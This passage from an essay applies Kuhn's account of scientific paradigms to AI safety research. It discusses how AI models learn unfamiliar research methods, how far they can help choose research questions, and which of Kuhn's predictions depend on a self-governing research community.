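By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included descriptions of the human method. These models corresponded to Planck's new generation, which grows up familiar with a new idea, but they arrived within months. Even so, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt only part of the method, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Both resembled the students Kuhn described, who understand a chapter but cannot solve the problems at the end of it.

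Choosing what to study may be harder still for AI systems. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. For safety research, Anthropic has built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals, in which the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with these answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. A test like this rewards agreement with established researchers, so a model that correctly predicted a paradigm change might do badly on it.

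For now, an AI system might help a safety team most after someone has decided what to measure in a new kind of model. It could then run hundreds of checks that would take people months. But if people choose the wrong test, it could quickly produce hundreds of misleading results.

### Which predictions need a self-governing community

The prediction about skill does not depend on having a community like Kuhn's. It concerns what individuals learn from worked examples, and a company's employee learns from them the same way a professor does. The AI systems' trouble with an unfamiliar training method suggests that the prediction might apply even when the researchers are not human.

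Long practice may also make researchers slower to adapt, whoever pays their salaries. But to resist for life, as Priestley did, a researcher needs an independent income or a secure post. An employer can end the resistance by reassigning researchers who remain unconvinced. Counting who works on a new model class could therefore make company staff look more adaptable than they are.

The prediction that researchers keep an approach until they have an alternative depends most on self-government. Kuhn assumed that researchers themselves decide when an approach has failed and whether they have a better one. But a manager or donor can stop work that has no replacement, or keep paying for a method after its users have lost confidence in it. A fair test of the prediction should leave out changes ordered by anyone other than the researchers.

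The prediction about communication requires rival groups rather than a single community, and AI safety has many such groups. But their disputes end differently from those in Kuhn's scientific community. Two groups might disagree for years about whether anyone can monitor latent reasoning, but a company that needs a monitor will choose one and release its product, and the losing side may remain unpersuaded.

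The prediction that a community will split is the only one that requires a single community at the start. Safety and ethics researchers were already largely separate before diffusion language models reached the market, so finding many groups in a later survey would not show that the new models had divided them. After companies stop selling an old model class, its specialists can also remain a separate group, with their own meetings and tests, only if a donor or a university is willing to pay for research on a product nobody uses.
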